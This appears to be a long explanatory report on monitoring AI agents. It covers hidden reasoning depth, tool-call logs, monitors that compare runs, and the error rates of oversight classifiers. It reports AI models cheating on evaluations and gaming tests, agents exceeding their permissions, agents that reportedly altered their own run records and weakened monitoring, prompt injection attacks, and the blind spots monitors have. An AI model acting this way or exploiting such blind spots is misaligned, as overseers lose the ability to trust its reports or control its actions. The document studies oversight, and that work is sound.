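The same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest of the four Gemma 3 models analyzed, which are Google's open models, and at most 11,662 for the largest. For the largest model, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing, and a model may not make good use of all the depth it has.

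Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of length D and a text of T tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

The formula rounds each logarithm up to a whole number. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If this model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its opaque serial depth is still 5,160, because every token is a readable point. But if developers changed the design so that the model fed its activations back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything, the depth would be about 5.2 million.

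By Redwood Research's measure, no open-source model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. New designs could change this quickly. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, describes models that pass stored activations from one token to the next, so that long reasoning can bypass the text. Such a model would still have to write tokens, but they could be meaningless filler.

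A tool call is also text, so when an agent with a standard design carries out a plan over fifty calls, its computation passes through readable tokens at every call. "Readable" here means only that the tokens are ordinary words or code. Redwood Research counts tokens as readable even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow. A call to a payment tool can also be clear without showing the plan behind it.

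### Problems solved without written working

Opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, so researchers also need to test how much models can do within that limit. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. Earlier models solved problems that take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes.

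Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning to deceive someone. Still, the jump is large, and it weakens the assumption that a model must write down its reasoning to do anything difficult. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who report AISI's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Lindsey reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

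It isn't clear why GPT-6 Astra improved so much. Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with a design change that made the model deeper, but does not claim to know the cause. Other explanations are possible. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some design changes have the same effect. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

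Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called for developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results. Constantin (2026) pointed out his co-authorship in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, when safety researchers raised concerns about the model in September.

A model that works out a payment in its activations still has to call the payment tool to make it, so the call still appears in the records. But if models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will have to infer more from the calls alone.

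### The argument for language agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drew a much larger conclusion from the readability of agents. They argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around language models make humanity much less likely to lose control of an artificial general intelligence.

A language agent is a system that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. One example is Sam Moore, a character in the simulated town of the Generative Agents project, who sets out one morning to run in a local election and spends the day asking neighbors for votes. A researcher can read his plan in the file that stores his memories.

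They argue that this design eases three problems. One is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over instead. Developers can simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one.

A system may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. An AI system that needed keys to open chests learned to collect keys for their own sake, and kept collecting them when there were far more keys than chests. A language model, by contrast, already has information about what keys are for.

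The last problem is that people cannot tell why a neural network acts as it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model inside the agent remains hard to interpret. A single unit may store unrelated information, for example about both dogs and cars. But human neurons are hard to interpret too, and people still explain one another's behavior by their beliefs and desires. The stored sentences are supposed to make the same kind of explanation possible for an agent.

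To show what this might mean for the overall risk, they start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2021. Each assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of a catastrophe once artificial general intelligence exists. They then reduce the first three probabilities, by a large amount in one version and a modest amount in the other.

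| Step | Carlsmith | Large cut | Modest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| People fail to stop this before losing control for good | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
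| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it is difficult to assign precise probabilities, and the table mostly translates phrases such as "very substantially" into numbers, but it does show how much depends on oversight. The cut in the third row assumes that people, or simpler AI systems, can read an agent's plans and disable it in time. If that assumption is wrong and the probability stays at 0.40, the totals rise to about 0.5% and 3.7%. Both are still below 10%, but that improvement would depend entirely on language agents being easier to make safe in the first place.

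That part of the argument is weaker now. The essay contrasts language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. But developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models too, as Korbak and colleagues describe. The shortcuts in Google's training run came from developers rewarding the wrong thing while training a language model. A clear instruction in English doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned in training.

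Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the more limited argument in 2023 that, for a given level of ability, it is safer to combine a smaller language model with better software around it than to rely on a larger model. People can oversee the steps between calls to the model more easily than the computation inside it, and a smaller model is less likely to be able to deceive them. OpenAI's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from changing the harness suggests that better software can add a lot of ability. But Christiano's comparison holds ability fixed, and developers have been improving both the software and the models.

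### Planning that stays inside the model

Critics of the language-agents argument say that dangerous planning could happen inside the model while the steps outside it look ordinary. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves imagine such a case, with an agent built on a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals. When a user asks the agent to organize a Valentine's Day party, the model writes what looks like a party plan but secretly serves those goals.

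They give two reasons to think this unlikely. First, the model has no information that its outputs control an agent, or about how the agent works, so nothing would lead it to answer misleadingly. Second, the model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where anyone could read it.

The first reason no longer applies to most agents. In the plumber example, the harness begins every prompt with a list of the tools the model can use, so the model has the information that its output can send email. Recent models also produce text about being observed. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

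The second reason is stronger, but it doesn't cover a model that would come up with the same plan every time, because that model doesn't need to store the plan. Suppose a model tends to divert payments whenever an invoice is large and nobody seems to be checking. It can make that decision afresh with each invoice, leaving nothing unusual in the agent's memory.

Opaque serial depth puts some limit on this. In a standard transformer, any plan the model never writes down has to fit within a few thousand dependent steps, or at most about 17,000 in the open models Redwood Research measured. A plan to divert a payment might fit easily. A campaign that has to adapt over several weeks to what other people do seems much harder to plan without notes, although the jump in AISI's results is a reason not to be too confident about which plans need them.

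Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that, as a precaution, developers could keep using an older model and improve only the agent's memory and tools, or have a trusted older model grade every plan for danger before the agent acts on it. Developers have not kept to older models. Grading plans is more practical, but the grader can judge only what the agent writes down, so it would approve the Valentine's Day party if the written plan looked harmless.

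They also considered the seemingly safer option of building systems that only answer questions, called "Oracle AI" in the earlier containment debate. They worried that such a system might unexpectedly develop goals as developers improved it. It would then have the same hidden computation as an agent, but no record of plans or actions to compare with its answers.

Hidden planning is a bigger problem for predicting what an agent will do than for establishing what it did. A model may divert payments without ever writing about it, but the money moves only when the harness runs a call containing an amount and an account number. The user can check both against the invoice.

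## What a record of calls leaves out

A payment call records the amount and account number, but not whether anyone allowed the payment or where the agent got the account number. Some harm doesn't show up in any single call because it depends on what a script did while it ran, or on the combined actions of several agents.

### Purpose and permission

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two test runs of a banking agent. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that appears in the transaction history. In the other, an attacker's email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. The sequence of tools is the same in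 both runs, so an auditor needs the arguments and the results of earlier calls to tell them apart.

A record of calls may not show whether an action was harmful. A payment to an unknown account could be theft or a user's first payment to a new plumber. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from AISI, describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight. It works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but it is not sufficient by itself.

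Knowing who approved each action would help with oversight, but many logs don't record it. Kekatos and colleagues replayed logs from three collections of agent tests through a program that checks each run against fixed rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) cites this finding as one reason why the failures of long-running agents are hard to trace to their causes.

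Kekatos and colleagues found approvals in none of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of the 483 from STAC and 2 of the 571 from R-Judge. But these are safety tests, not products in use. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent does everything else, so the user can't approve anything. In τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail tasks, the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the change. The gap comes from how people design the tests, and developers can fix it.

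If a record leaves out approvals, a rule such as "no transfer without earlier approval" flags every transfer. Five rules of this kind flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on one AgentDojo agent, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. Without timestamps, time limits cannot be checked either. If consent to export data lasts 24 hours, a log that gives only the order of events cannot show whether an export happened 12 hours later, which is allowed, or 48 hours later, which is a violation.

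Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms by using more of each run's history, flagging a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless banking runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. However, an attacker can write part of that history. One planted line, formatted like a directory entry, made the monitor accept 94% of the transfers it had flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This defeated all the planted lines they tried, but it would not help against an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

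Shah and Kathrotia propose that every log entry have twelve fields, including the time, an approval ID, the source of the data, and the state of the system before and after the action. The harness already has all of this when it runs a call, but the approval field will stay empty if the product never asks the user anything. An approval can also cover more than the user meant it to. They cite work showing that when agents retry a task or resume after a crash, one approval can lead to several executions. The harness therefore also has to count how often it has used each approval.

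Logs are also poor at showing what an agent failed to do. Suppose a user asks for a backup before an update, and the agent only runs the update. Every recorded call is proper, but the backup call is missing. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark in which unfulfilled obligations outnumbered forbidden actions. A reviewer can catch such omissions only if the record keeps the user's instructions alongside the calls. Harnesses can lose those instructions when they condense a long history to save space. In one set of tests, the condensed versions kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints.

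### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

If an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message, the record shows both events but not whether the message revealed any of the file's contents. Such leaks are hard to police for a mathematical reason.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

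1. The monitor can judge each run alone, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Each violation occurs at a definite step. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

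"No agent opens a file without permission" is a safety property because an agent breaks it at the moment it opens a file without permission. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because the printer might still become free no matter how long someone has waited. Changing the rule to "nobody waits more than 100 steps" makes it a safety property.

A ban on leaking information does not meet the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, which a record of one run does not show.

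Suppose a company gives its office assistant the rule "no outside email after reading the payroll file". This is almost the same as an example of Schneider's, which bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor is very simple. It notes when the agent opens the payroll file, and from then on it blocks every email to an outside address. Here is how the rule works in three runs:

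| Run | What the agent does after reading the payroll file | Result under the rule | Do salaries reach an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emails Priya's salary of $61,000 to a recruiter | Flagged | Yes |
| B | Emails a florist to confirm Friday's delivery | Flagged | No |
| C | Copies the salaries into a document shared with an outside contractor | Not flagged | Yes |

The rule works in run A. In run B it stops a harmless email, and in run C it misses a leak.

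The company could extend the rule to shared documents, but an agent could still put a salary in a calendar invitation, a file name or a web search. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep within it, and that the rule must cover them all. The company could instead forbid all outside contact after the agent reads the file. That would stop the leaks, but also the florist's email and most other useful work. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule of this sort.

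### Rules that compare runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of rules that cover several runs at once. Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system obeys it if every run in T is also in P. A hyperproperty is a set H whose members are sets of runs, and the system obeys it if T itself is a member of H. A limit on average response time across all runs is a simple example, because whether one slow run is acceptable may depend on how fast the others are.

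The company wants outsiders to see the same thing in any two runs that start from the same request and the same data except for the salaries. A requirement like this, which compares runs, is called a hyperproperty. A tester can check it by changing Priya's salary from $61,000 to $74,000 in a copy of the payroll file and running the agent again. The recruiter's email changes in run A and the shared document changes in run C, but the florist's email in run B stays the same. The comparison gives the right answer in all three cases, as long as the tester looks at everything an outsider could see.

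In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI agents. Their main example is a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. It might offer Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so either message looks fine. But the choice of day depends on whether there is an interview, so someone who knows the pattern could work out from an offer of Thursday that there is one.

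Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it cannot catch any violation of this kind, however capable it is. The rule forbids a certain difference between two runs, and a single run can't differ from itself, so on its own it always complies. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore never flags any run.

Pandey and colleagues surveyed six agent guardrails and found that none compares one run with another. They also constructed a violation involving two runs and showed it to nine language models. The models almost always approved it when they checked the actions one at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs together.

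The proof allows a monitor to catch some leaks if it accepts some false alarms, and many leaks leave clues in a single run. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an upper limit for any monitor that sees only one run:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor catches and the share of clean runs it lets through, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaking runs look from clean ones, on a scale from 0 (exactly alike) to 1 (never alike). If TV is 0.4, a monitor that judges one run at a time can score at most 70%.

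Monitors also miss errors that the record does contain. In Xu's tests, a customer asks an assistant for a detail from their own account, and the assistant sometimes gives another customer's detail instead. Nobody can tell from the reply alone that a street address belongs to someone else, but "your delivery address is O+" is obviously wrong because O+ is a blood type. A 20-line program caught every error of the obvious kind, while nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy. Telling the models to check whether the answer was the right type of value raised the average to 83.8%.

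The models could not make up for a missing second run by predicting one. When Xu asked them to predict what the assistant would have said with different data and compare that with its actual reply, they scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. They scored 90.0% when given a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

Comparing runs is also difficult because language models rarely word a reply the same way twice, so most differences mean nothing. When monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

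If the agent's choices are partly random, two runs may not be enough to prove anything. Pandey and colleagues note that in this case comparing samples gives only statistical evidence. Xu shows that the number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

An auditor may also have trouble finding runs to compare, because ordinary logs will seldom contain two that are identical except for Priya's salary. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) address this shortage by having the monitor construct additional runs. For an agent, a constructed run needs a copy of the tools as well as the data, because a run that used the real tools would email the florist again.

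A more common approach is to label the data. The harness labels everything from the payroll file as confidential, carries the label along when the agent uses the data, and blocks any call that would send data with that label to an outsider. This works within a single run and would catch both A and C, but it depends on accurate information about the tools. *APPA* (2026), which describes a labeling system for agents, notes that the system's checks are limited by what each tool declares about the data it adds. If a tool reads and sends data in the same call, checking the labels before the call is not enough.

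Labels also miss the scheduling leak, because the message contains no marked data. The harness could treat everything the agent does after seeing marked data as marked, but that would block the florist's email again. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar problem with labels for untrusted content. If the harness condenses many messages into one summary, a single untrusted message can make the whole summary untrusted.

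### One call, many actions

Labels and rules apply to the steps that a monitor receives, and one step can run a whole script. The script could read 200 files, delete 12 of them and contact three websites, while the call record contains only the command that started it and its final output.

The same thing can happen when an agent writes code that uses its other tools. For example, the model might write a short program that emails each of forty customers, instead of calling the mail tool forty times. This is faster, but if the harness records only the program's launch, the record will contain one entry for all forty emails.

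Keeping the full text of the program helps a reviewer who has time to read it. But the program might download more code when it runs, or behave differently depending on a file that has since changed. Routing each tool call inside the program through the harness is better, because the harness can then record each call separately. This only works if the program cannot bypass the harness, for example through its own network connection.

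*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing the work of OpenAI's Codex. Codex can notify other software before and after a tool call, but these notifications may not cover every way of calling a tool. Kim, Miao and Liu therefore use a copy of the full transcript as the main record.

Another option is to record at the operating-system level, which can also capture any other programs that a script starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents running on Linux.

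AgentSight records the messages between an agent and its model, capturing them in unencrypted form on the agent's computer. It also records which files, programs and connections the agent and its scripts open. It links the two records by tracing which program started which, looking for events within a fraction of a second of the model's reply, and matching details such as file names. In tests on three coding tasks, AgentSight increased the running time by an average of 2.9%.

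In one demonstration, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program. The instructions that came with the program led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read these and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. A single attack is weak evidence of how often AgentSight would catch others.

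Operating-system records are more complete than call records but harder to interpret. In these records, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing malicious code. There is also far more to read. A team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events even after AgentSight had merged related ones. A language model used to interpret the events has to read text that an attacker may have written, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can aim prompt injections at this kind of checker too.

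### Harm spread over many agents or sessions

A complete record of one run may not show harm that several runs cause together. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, and five agents each pay the same new supplier $900. The supplier gets $4,500, and each of the five records shows a payment within the limit.

Agents can leak a secret in the same way. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into several pieces and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. For example, someone could split the door code 4812 into the numbers 7301, 2964 and 4547. These add up to 14,812, and the last four digits are the code. If the first two numbers are random, any two of the three reveal nothing about the code, so a monitor has to see all three to detect the leak.

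An agent's memory can connect one session to another. Shah and Kathrotia describe a case in which an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and saves some of the page to its memory. In a later session, the harness adds this memory to the prompt, and the agent does something forbidden. The calls from the later session show this action but not the page that led to it.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness make a record whenever it moves information, not only when it runs a tool. It would therefore also make a record when it saves something to memory, condenses a conversation, passes work to another agent or undoes earlier steps. They tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults of six kinds. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faults, compared with 98.3% for the full records, and neither raised any false alarms. That 16.7% is 20 faults, and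 there were 20 of each kind, so the log may have caught only one kind. The test probably overstates how well the full records work, because they were designed to reveal these kinds of fault. The basic checks typically added less than a tenth of a millisecond for each record.

Monitors can also combine evidence from several runs. Xu cites an experiment in which attackers spread harmful changes to a program over a series of edits. Adding a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up across edits helped cut the evasion rate for these gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

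The main difficulty is knowing which runs belong together. A set of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) points out that a monitor of this kind must store the runs it has seen and keep checking the growing collection as new ones arrive. If a secret might be split into any number of pieces, no fixed group size is large enough.

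Investigators can narrow the search by looking for something the runs have in common, such as the supplier that received all five payments, but only if the records include the right links. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods captured individual agents' activity well but captured interactions between agents less consistently. When the agents belong to different companies, it is possible that nobody has all the records.

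### False records and independent ones

A record can also be false. An entry may have been wrong when it was written, which a hash chain cannot detect, or someone may have changed it later, as happened to some transcripts in July 2026.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write every record, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They acknowledge that an attacker can still steer the agent towards a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with so many events that it fails to record some.

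Independent records help with both mistakes and tampering. Suppose the office assistant runs a script called report.py, which copies the payroll file to the contractor's shared document. Four systems might each have a record of this:

| Where the record is | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent ran report.py, which finished without errors | What the script did |
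| Operating system | The script opened the payroll file and connected to an outside address | Whether it sent the salaries |
| Network equipment | 48 kilobytes went to a document-sharing service at 14:02 | The content, because it was encrypted |
| Document-sharing service | The account "office-assistant" edited a document that the contractor can open | Which agent was using the account |

If the agent claims that it only checked the payroll file for errors, the other records contradict it. To hide the leak, the agent would have to alter all of them consistently, and it may have no access to the network equipment or the document service. The operating system's record is the least independent of the three because it is first written on the same computer the agent runs on. An agent that gains administrator rights there may be able to turn the recorder off.

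Combining the four records takes work because their clocks may disagree by a few seconds and several agents may share the "office-assistant" account. Wang and colleagues found that records from outside the agent's software usually contain less information about the agent, so someone has to work out which agent each event belongs to. Few of the logging methods they reviewed combined records from outside the software with detailed information from inside it.

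Software can help assemble the evidence, but its conclusions need checking too. LEDGER, for example, uses an AI model to group a session's records and connect the agent's claims to the files and tests that support them. Kim and colleagues describe these connections as an interpretation and keep them separate from the original records, so that a reviewer can go back to the records and check.

Wang and colleagues' survey of ways to trace agents' actions also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. The four records might show that the assistant shared the salaries because of a note in its memory that the contractor was preparing the company's tax return. They would not show whether the note was true or whether anyone had approved sharing the file. If the harness kept no record of approvals, the investigator will have to ask the payroll manager.

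## How often reviewers and monitors find misconduct in the records

Usually nobody knows which of thousands of tool calls was harmful, so a person or a monitor has to pick it out from the harmless ones. An investigator who already suspects a particular payment can go straight to its record.

Two rates measure how well reviewers and monitors find misconduct. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases they flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag. Either rate is easy to improve at the other's expense. For example, a monitor that flags everything catches every harmful case but also flags every harmless one.

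### Reading actions with or without the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a reasoning model that learned to cheat while they were training it on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before all its tests had run. They used an older model, GPT-4o, as a monitor. It caught 60% of the cheating when it read only the reasoning model's actions and 95% when it also read the chain of thought. The chain of thought helped because a command that ends a program early can have an innocent purpose.

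OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 13 evaluations that measure how easy a model is to monitor. A monitor's score is its detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless runs it lets through. A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and lets through 95% of harmless runs scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor.

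The gap also appears in looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only actions did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning or all the messages. On some tasks, the gap widened as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the model's final answer became shorter and stopped mentioning a cue in the prompt, although its reasoning still linked that cue to the answer. The "action" in these examples was a written answer to a question, so the result applies only loosely to agents that call tools.

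Monitors that read only actions may be becoming less effective. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a simulation by Taylor and colleagues at AISI, recent models evaded one such monitor markedly more often than earlier models did.

### Cheating found in evaluation logs

AISI has searched its own test records for cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking into simulated systems within set rules. A language model then reads the full record of each run, both reasoning and actions, and marks any step that broke the rules.

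AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes before each action, produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. A monitor that read only reasoning would therefore have missed much of the cheating. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, because Baker and colleagues' better monitor also read the actions. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

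AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated the monitor's miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. Those examples can't include methods that no one has recognized as cheating, so the true miss rate could be higher than the estimate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did a similar search. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) gives the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models did this in 0.3% of logs by finding flags or walkthroughs online. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they looked up a newer version of the code in 0.1% of logs and disabled checks or otherwise gamed the tests in 0.2%. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench,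 where the task is to exploit a particular security flaw.

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader accepted this as a success.

In the search described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case. Few companies could give a monitor this much information, because ordinary work doesn't come with a written description of the intended solution.

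CAISI's rates are much lower than AISI's partly because CAISI counted only successful attempts, and it found that unsuccessful ones were far more common. For example, every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and none of the guesses worked.

Log review can also find harm that test scores don't show. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks. They searched some of the logs with Docent, which uses language models to look for behavior that the user describes. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases of an agent locating the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or in research papers. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

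Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details while failing the task, so reviewers can tell the two apart only by reading the log.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of Docent's flagged runs by hand. They can use this to estimate how many of the flags were correct, but not how much misconduct Docent missed.

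*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the purpose of the search. Someone looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should try above all to avoid misses, since people can discard the false alarms by hand. This is good advice for a few thousand test runs, but checking the false alarms takes a lot of labor when agents make millions of calls.

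### How auto mode judges tool calls

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default to approve each command or file change. Auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives most of these decisions to software. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run freely. So do edits inside the project folder, because users can review them later through version control. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each call before it runs.

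The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could be persuasive but false, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of earlier calls, which are the main way an attacker's text gets in.

When Anthropic gave the classifier the explanations and results too, it missed more overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The classifier missed the fewest when Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

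This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that more text makes a better monitor, because the two monitors look for different evidence. A model's intent to cheat on a test is likely to appear in its reasoning, whereas a user's permission for a deletion is in the user's own messages. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. A classifier that reads only actions can still stop a model that hides its reasons, and reading the reasoning may expose a model whose actions look ordinary.

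If the tool results are removed and an agent cancels "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, where the same model receives the same text but reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of calls:

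| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear calls that the first stage flagged. It therefore reduces false alarms, from 850 to 40 in the first set, but also clears some of the dangerous calls that the first stage caught.

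Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real work. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. In one case, it treated a user's request that the agent clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

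### Monitoring inside the laboratories

Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

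A reviewer could recognize each of these from the call and the request, without the agent's reasoning. An agent's interference with its own oversight is harder to recognize this way. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. In these cases the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning, even though OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become significantly harder to monitor.

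Lists of incidents like these show that monitoring catches some serious actions, but they don't show what share it catches, because nobody knows how many similar actions went unnoticed.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds small, but its effect depends on how rare harmful calls are. Suppose agents make a million calls and 100 of them are harmful. That proportion is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and the real one will vary from company to company. A monitor with the rates that Anthropic measured for both stages would do the following:

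1. It catches 83% of the 100 harmful calls, which is 83, and misses 17.
2. It flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless calls, which is about 4,000.
3. It raises about 4,083 alarms in total, and 83 of them, or 2%, are real.

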